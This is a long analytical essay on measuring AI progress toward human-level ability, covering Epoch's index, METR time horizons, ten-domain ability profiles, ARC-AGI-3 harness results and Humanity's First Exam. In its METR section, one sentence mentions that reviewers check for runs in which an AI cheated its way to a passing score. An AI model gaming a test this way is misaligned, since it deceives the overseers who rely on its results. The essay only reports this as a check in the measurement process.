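Steady progress can look like a leap on a single benchmark. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives an expected score of 12% for a model with a capability of 140, 50% for one at 150, 88% for one at 160 and 98% for one at 170. Each model is 10 points more capable than the last, but the expected score rises by 38 percentage points per step in the middle of the curve and only 10 near the top.

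Something like this happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models rose from below 10% on the hardest tier with Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% with Fable 5 in about half a year. Yet Fable 5 was only half a point above Epoch's trend. Opus 4.5 had been about 4 points below it, so part of the leap was catching up.

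Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor can mislead in the same way. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) describes the largest jump between consecutive leading releases on APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, from 45% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% for Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored nearly 5 points higher on Epoch's index, equal to about four months of progress. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored almost as high as Fable 5 on the index in April.

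A second index helps to check such gaps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked GPT-6 Astra level with Fable 5.1, whereas Epoch's scores put GPT-6 Astra 2 points ahead. Epoch's uncertainty for recent models is about 3 points either way, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more capable.

Benchmark saturation can hide a real jump. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to estimate how precisely one result locates an AI on Epoch's index. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier locates the AI to within 0.75 points, or about three weeks of progress. At 95%, the uncertainty is 4 points, or more than three months. Without harder tests, a much better model might look only slightly better, and a series of such models might look like a plateau.

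The choice of scale can also change the shape of a trend. *General capability* points out that progress looks like a shallow straight line on Epoch's index but curves upward when plotted by time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Both can be accurate, because a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index. A steady gain of 14 points a year would therefore mean nearly three doublings a year. Changing the scale can turn a straight line into an accelerating curve, but it can't remove a real gap between one model and the next.

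The essay's more worrying objection to the 2024 speed-up is that the index and the time horizon may share a measurement error, because researchers design benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence for the speed-up than it seems.

Developers can also train specifically for the tests. Three of the four measures in Epoch's April report showed faster progress, and they are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it showed no speed-up. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a speed-up. Still, the faster trend may apply better to easily checked work than to most professions.

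Finally, public scores leave out models that companies have not released. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If capability rose steadily by 14 points a year, eight months without a release would produce an apparent jump of about 9 points. A real jump could also occur inside a company without appearing in the public index. Dating models by when they finished training would help, but companies would have to disclose those dates and the models' scores.

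### Results that would favour a rival

When testing for a sudden transition, the size of the jump matters most. Epoch's September trend line reaches 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. A score of 176 on that version of the index would be surprising, but about one record in twenty should fall above the range even if the trend continues. A score of 183, a year ahead of the line, would be much harder to explain as chance.

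Even then, one would have to rule out a delayed release and training aimed at the tests. The evidence for a sudden transition would be strong if the gains also appeared on new tests in fields where answers are hard to check automatically, and if the company's unreleased models had shown no earlier sign of them. The jump would also have to start from well below human level and close most of the gap. A jump like o1's is compatible with a gradual transition, since intermediate systems can arrive in uneven steps.

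A plateau takes longer to establish. No model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 between 9 June and the end of August 2026, but progress then returned to the trend with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4 held the record for about a year after March 2023, longer than any model since, and faster progress followed. If progress slowed from 14 points a year back to 6, that would be a trend break, and it would delay human-level AI but not necessarily prevent it.

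If gains shrank towards zero for more than a year, that would be evidence of a plateau, provided test scores still had room to rise and companies' internal models had stalled too. The evidence would be stronger if spending kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, and a lasting standstill despite such growth would suggest that existing methods were reaching their limits. Scores up to late 2026 show no such standstill, which is evidence against predictions that progress would stop by then. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden transition, which could still follow a smooth trend.

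## How long a task AI can finish

Epoch's index can show that one model is better than another, but a score of 166 gives little idea of what the model can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

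A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures it

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full written instructions, and a program can score the result. The set METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, and by its count 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. A task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task if each repair exposes a new fault.

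METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. About four people usually try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours rather than two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

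METR times people who are new to the code they work on, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR then connects the AI to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI cheated its way to a passing score. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

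log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *α* sets the AI's general level, and *β* is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the left side is zero. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

An AI's 50% success rate combines tasks with consistent results and tasks it completes only some of the time. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

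### What two horizons imply about a longer task

Two points are enough to determine the curve. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), gave GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures probably belong to a different model, because they closely match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early 2026, and a later report puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. But they are realistic enough to illustrate the curve.

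Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. Over that range the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even, so *β* = ln 4 ÷ 3.36 = 0.412. A 40-hour task is another 1.74 doublings longer than a 12-hour one. Therefore

log odds = −0.412 × 1.74 = −0.716

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.716) ≈ 33%

A model with these two horizons would complete about a third of week-long tasks, though someone who knew only that it has a 12-hour horizon might expect it to complete none.

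The answer depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an AI is equally likely to fail in each successive stretch of a task. If its success rate halves with every 12 hours of task length, it completes only 10% of 40-hour tasks. That curve would also put the 80% horizon at 3.9 hours, which doesn't match METR's estimate of 70 minutes. But the mismatch is weak evidence against the curve, because METR doesn't measure the 50% and 80% horizons independently. In a January 2026 note on limitations, METR explained that its own curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

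### The trend and the November 2026 update

Horizons have grown faster in recent years. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to that point. The latest estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, which means horizons are now growing about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

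| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

By early 2026 METR's tests had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra warned against taking that number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to how the data were analysed. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but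 barely affected older ones. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would be at the top of the range Cotra thought likely for the end of 2026.

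If the trend continues, the horizon will reach a working month of 160 hours by mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected that around 2030. A working year of 2,000 hours would follow in mid-2028, or in early 2030 if the doubling time went back to seven months.

The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One obvious reason is the time people need to complete the tasks. Four attempts at a month-long task take 640 hours of skilled work, and thirty such tasks would take almost ten working years. METR can ask experts to estimate the times instead, but then the scale depends on guesses for the long tasks needed to test the best models. If METR also spent four months preparing and timing a new set of tasks, the horizon would more than double before the set was ready.

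### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested work that a program can't easily score, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. For example, it may take months to find out whether a model chose a good research direction. If models were improving only at easily scored work, their horizons could keep doubling while they remained unable to do much of what professionals do.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in one of the new tests designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, told MIT Technology Review that the results were no surprise and that much more work was needed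 to understand them.

These results count against the idea that current models are already at human level in every kind of intellectual work. They are much weaker evidence about whether the transition is gradual, because one round of tests can't show a trend. METR could learn more by giving the same tests to later models. If the evaluations those models produced gradually became more useful, that would support a gradual transition. If horizons on programming tasks grew another tenfold while the evaluations got no better, that would suggest that existing methods lack something, as the plateau hypothesis requires.

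### How far to trust the numbers

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation without that assumption, accounting for the small number of human attempts, the people who failed and the tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change in either direction would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold.

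The horizons themselves are much less certain. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail.

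An error that affects all tasks equally moves every model up or down together, so the trend stays the same. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift forecasts by only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

An error that grew with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks are longer than METR estimated, and horizons have grown even faster than the chart shows.

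Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizons passed through the easy range between those dates, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

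### Whether any horizon counts as human level

METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Employees have knowledge of their projects and colleagues that the people METR timed lacked. Horizons differ between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

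The last of these can make a large difference. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are the most like real work. Those models are now old, but the gap between tidy tasks and real ones may remain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work. A horizon also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, which METR studied separately in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

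Reliability is another difficulty. An employee who failed at half of all one-day tasks would not keep the job for long. If the curve with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would make the result unreliable. The 19-second figure is too speculative to treat as a measurement, but it shows how little a 50% horizon guarantees about routine work.

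People often fail at long tasks too, and a horizon measured at a fixed success rate ignores this. If only 30% of skilled people could complete some month-long project, an AI that completed it 40% of the time would be better than most of them, even though its 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) would be under a month. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares AIs with people's own success rates. It estimated that AI would match people on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or a stronger group of people in late 2026. Its author doubts that the human data are good enough to give an accurate date, and mainly argues that horizons at a fixed success rate probably understate progress towards human level.

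It seems right to say that an AI reaches human level on a stated set of tasks when it succeeds at least as often as a typical worker at every task length the work involves. This does not require an infinite time horizon, since people's tasks are finite and people don't always finish them. But a 50% time horizon on software tasks, however long, would not show that AI can do most human professions. Testing that claim would require the same comparison with workers in many fields, using tasks as messy as the real ones and giving both the AI and the person time to learn the background.

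### What a flattening or a leap would show

If the longest horizon is 40 hours now, it should reach 400 by November 2027 on the current trend. If it were still 40 then, that would be strong evidence of a plateau, provided that METR's tasks included plenty that people could do and the models could not. Without such tasks, the measured horizon might have stopped rising only because the models had completed every task that wasn't broken.

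A slowdown would be harder to detect. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach about 130 hours in November 2027, a third of the 400 hours expected. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was twelve times the bottom, and one measurement that imprecise would not be enough to distinguish 130 hours from 400. Researchers would need to measure several models or use a better set of tasks.

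The data so far can't rule out a later plateau. METR found that an exponential curve fits the trend up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not use an S-shaped curve, because small errors in the early data would completely change the predicted ceiling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit the newer data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Horizons have grown to a working week, which rules out a plateau at an hour or a day but not one at a month.

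Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching eight hours would have taken another 1.8 doublings, or about eight months at that year's pace, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been faster in 2025 but without any very large jump. The horizon later rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. At a four-month doubling time, that rise would have taken five months, but both horizon estimates are uncertain, so it is poor evidence of a discontinuity.

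Horizons can also grow sharply when ability changes much less. In the example with horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes, the AI succeeds at 98% of one-minute tasks. Suppose a new model is no better at those, but as tasks get longer, its log odds of success fall only half as fast, perhaps because it notices and repairs its own mistakes. Its success rate on 40-hour tasks rises from 33% to 83%, and its 50% horizon rises from 12 hours to 8,640 hours, more than four working years. This resembles Yudkowsky's chain reaction, in which a small change near a threshold has an enormous effect.

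METR's data up to May 2026 show little sign of such a change. Nguyen and Fithian found that new results are predicted better by a statistical model with the same *β* for every AI, meaning that success falls off equally fast as tasks get longer, than by one that gives each AI its own rate. So horizons seem to have grown mainly because AIs improved at tasks of all lengths. If *β* started to fall from one AI to the next, researchers could see it in tasks of a few minutes to a few days, without timing anyone on a four-year task.

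## Breadth of ability compared with people

METR's time horizons are based mostly on software work, while the definitions of human-level intelligence cover most professions or most cognitive tasks. Current models exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Testing generality therefore requires measuring many abilities, comparing each with human performance, and deciding how much a single weak ability should count against many strong ones.

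### From levels to profiles

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, grades AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they perform at that level. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "superhuman" ones outperform everyone. The paper classes the chess machine Deep Blue as exceptional but narrow. It classes ChatGPT in 2023 as emerging AGI, because ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks.

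A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a system rated competent could still be useless at the rest. Morris and colleagues had no standard set of tasks, and they called their ratings of systems approximate.

DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single level with a profile across ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of those people the system beats. A system that falls below the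 human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

Most people would not beat the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass. A machine could therefore do a typical person's work without meeting this standard.

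Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones. They find large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google has offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the weakest coverage, according to Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*

### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models using a definition based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% represents somebody who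 has mastered all ten, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than a college degree implies.

| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
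| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, but the table gives little reason to expect that, because memory storage, memory retrieval, and speed did not improve. If those three domains stay where they were, the total can't exceed 77%, however much the other seven improve.

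Nobody seems to have published an official score for a model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, used the 2025 scores. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by at least 16 points since GPT-5, so the table is badly out of date. The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders might reach different totals.

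The score of zero for storing memories matters most. The tests include recalling the plot of a film the user showed the system last weekend, or applying a format they agreed on earlier in the week. Developers often work around this weakness by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

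A test that measures only results should count a workaround for missing memory wherever it works. A system that rereads its notes every morning might do well at a job that needs a page of background, but it would do worse at one that depends on years of dealing with the same clients. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the workaround is not a general substitute for memory, but how many jobs it is good enough for is still an empirical question.

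### How the total decides the verdict

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81, which sounds close to human level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0, and so is its minimum. The table shows what happens as the weak domain improves and the other nine stay at 90.

| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
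|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| 50 | 86 | 85 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system that cannot retain new information can still get nearly full marks for speed, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warn that a model that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

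The geometric mean is 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show any of the progress between them. It can also make a small improvement look like a sudden transition. In the example, one extra point in the weak domain raises the geometric mean from 0 to 57, although the system has hardly changed.

The right average depends on how jobs combine abilities. Suppose, artificially, that every profession needs three of the ten abilities and that all ten are in equal demand. A system missing one ability is then ruled out of 30% of professions and could still do most of them. If every profession needs seven of the ten, the same gap rules out 70%. Nobody has measured how jobs combine the ten abilities, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work. Until they do, a single total can't show whether a system meets Müller and Bostrom's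 standard of being able to do most human professions.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Fixing the domains in advance prevents a system from passing only because the selected tasks favour it. But covering many domains is not the same as coping with new conditions, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes. The ARC Prize foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is meant to test how well a system copes with new conditions. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

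To set a human baseline for each level, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished. It scores AI systems by comparing their move counts with that baseline. People can solve all the games, but an individual often doesn't finish or takes more moves than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

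Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and MindStudio, a software company, mentions another model at around 30%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

That software, called a harness, determines what a model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes to itself, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest part of the record once it grows too long. OpenAI found in July that losing the reasoning had been hurting GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material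 instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both arrangements at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
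| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, so the fair comparison is between the maximum-effort figures, 62.7% and 98.6%. When its reasoning was kept, the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the effort setting made almost no difference.

The harness can't account for most of GPT-6 Astra's score, because similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role. Wu more accurately describes 62.7% as closer to the ability of the model alone and 99.9% as the result of a system tuned as a whole.

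Both measurements are legitimate. ARC Prize needs the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The second figure seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because a person who had to forget their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and OpenAI's products do retain earlier reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, provided that people get the same tools. Otherwise, a system that looks up answers on the internet could appear to have a good memory.

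The machine is still more expensive than people. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts at ARC Prize's rates, even with a bonus for every game completed.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change, but the model was almost exactly on trend on Epoch's index. One explanation, based on ARC Prize's own analysis, is that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a moderate gain in understanding can turn a very low score into a very high one. The leap on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence of a jump in general ability. It also doesn't fill the gap in long-term memory, because keeping a train of thought through one game is much easier than remembering last month's work. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals,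 unlike much of real life.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can master something new, while *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are dependable on easy questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 questions, each with three close variants, making 544 in all. The researchers chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and that at least three out of four people had answered correctly in their original form.

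On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter score requires a model to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total. On that score, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall on the same few questions every time. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. This is why it got all 16 right much more often than the 70% expected if each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

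The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable. On the original versions of the final questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Nobody asked the same person 16 times, but if human errors were independent, people would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Their errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure.

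The exam shows that models and people find different things hard. On a larger set of draft questions, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%. The models showed the opposite order on the final questions, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

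Extra thinking does little to improve models' performance on vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics but only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

The researchers selected the questions to expose failures, so the results overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which makes comparisons among these newer models more informative.

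### What filling the gaps would look like

Vision is the clearest case so far of a weak ability catching up. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for vision on the Hendrycks scale, and GPT-5 scored 4. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, the strict score rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are wide, but the gradual hypothesis predicts this kind of improvement through several partly capable systems, and the improvement makes a plateau in vision unlikely.

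The same pattern in memory would be stronger evidence, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero there. If the transition is gradual, systems should first retain what they learn for a few days, then for weeks, then for a whole project, and each improvement should let them do more kinds of work. The lowest scores in the profile should rise from one model to the next, even if the total score grows more slowly because the strong domains have reached their maximum scores.

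Under the sudden hypothesis, one or two abilities would stay close to zero while the others improved, until a new system acquired the missing abilities all at once. Much of the work that depended on them would then become possible at the same time. The arithmetic mean might barely change, since raising one of ten domains from 0 to 90 adds only 9 points. Researchers would therefore need to look at the separate scores and at whether a wide range of new tasks became possible. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the same model at 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows.

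If the plateau hypothesis is right, the weak domains will stay flat through several generations of models despite heavy investment, and the strong ones will reach their limits. If only memory storage failed, the Hendrycks total would stop at 90%. A flat total alone wouldn't distinguish a plateau from the period before a sudden jump. Learning is one of the abilities most likely to decide the matter, but its tests are among the poorest, so a lack of measured progress there could be due to the tests.

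## Whether current systems already qualify or lack something essential

Critics say today's AI lacks several abilities altogether, including long-term memory. Others believe AI already has general intelligence and may have had it since 2023. Both positions challenge the claim that a gradual transition is underway. If AI has already reached human level, the transition is over. If it lacks something that further development of present methods can't supply, progress will stall until somebody finds a new method.

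### The case for arrival

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the most important parts of AGI already existed. They compared ChatGPT and its rivals to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it for many purposes, which made it the first general-purpose electronic computer.

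"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" argues that language models are general because of the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input they can handle. It emphasizes in-context learning, the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples, whereas earlier AI systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for. For instance, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask a model for some.

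According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas has since described language as an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word well, a program has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. Musser notes that language works differently in people, who can lose it through brain damage and still play chess or compose music.

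The models of 2023 qualified if "general" refers only to the range of tasks they could attempt, but that range doesn't show that they could do most professions as well as a typical person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks that can be described in words and have measurable results. This limit excludes much of the work requiring judgment that METR has tested. They also accepted that models able to pass law and medical exams were not fully qualified lawyers or doctors.

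Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, made a broader case. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the four academics think AI deserves the same treatment. They proposed three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in a University of California article:

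| Tier | What it requires | Met by early 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

The first tier is named after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass as human in a written conversation. In one such test in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

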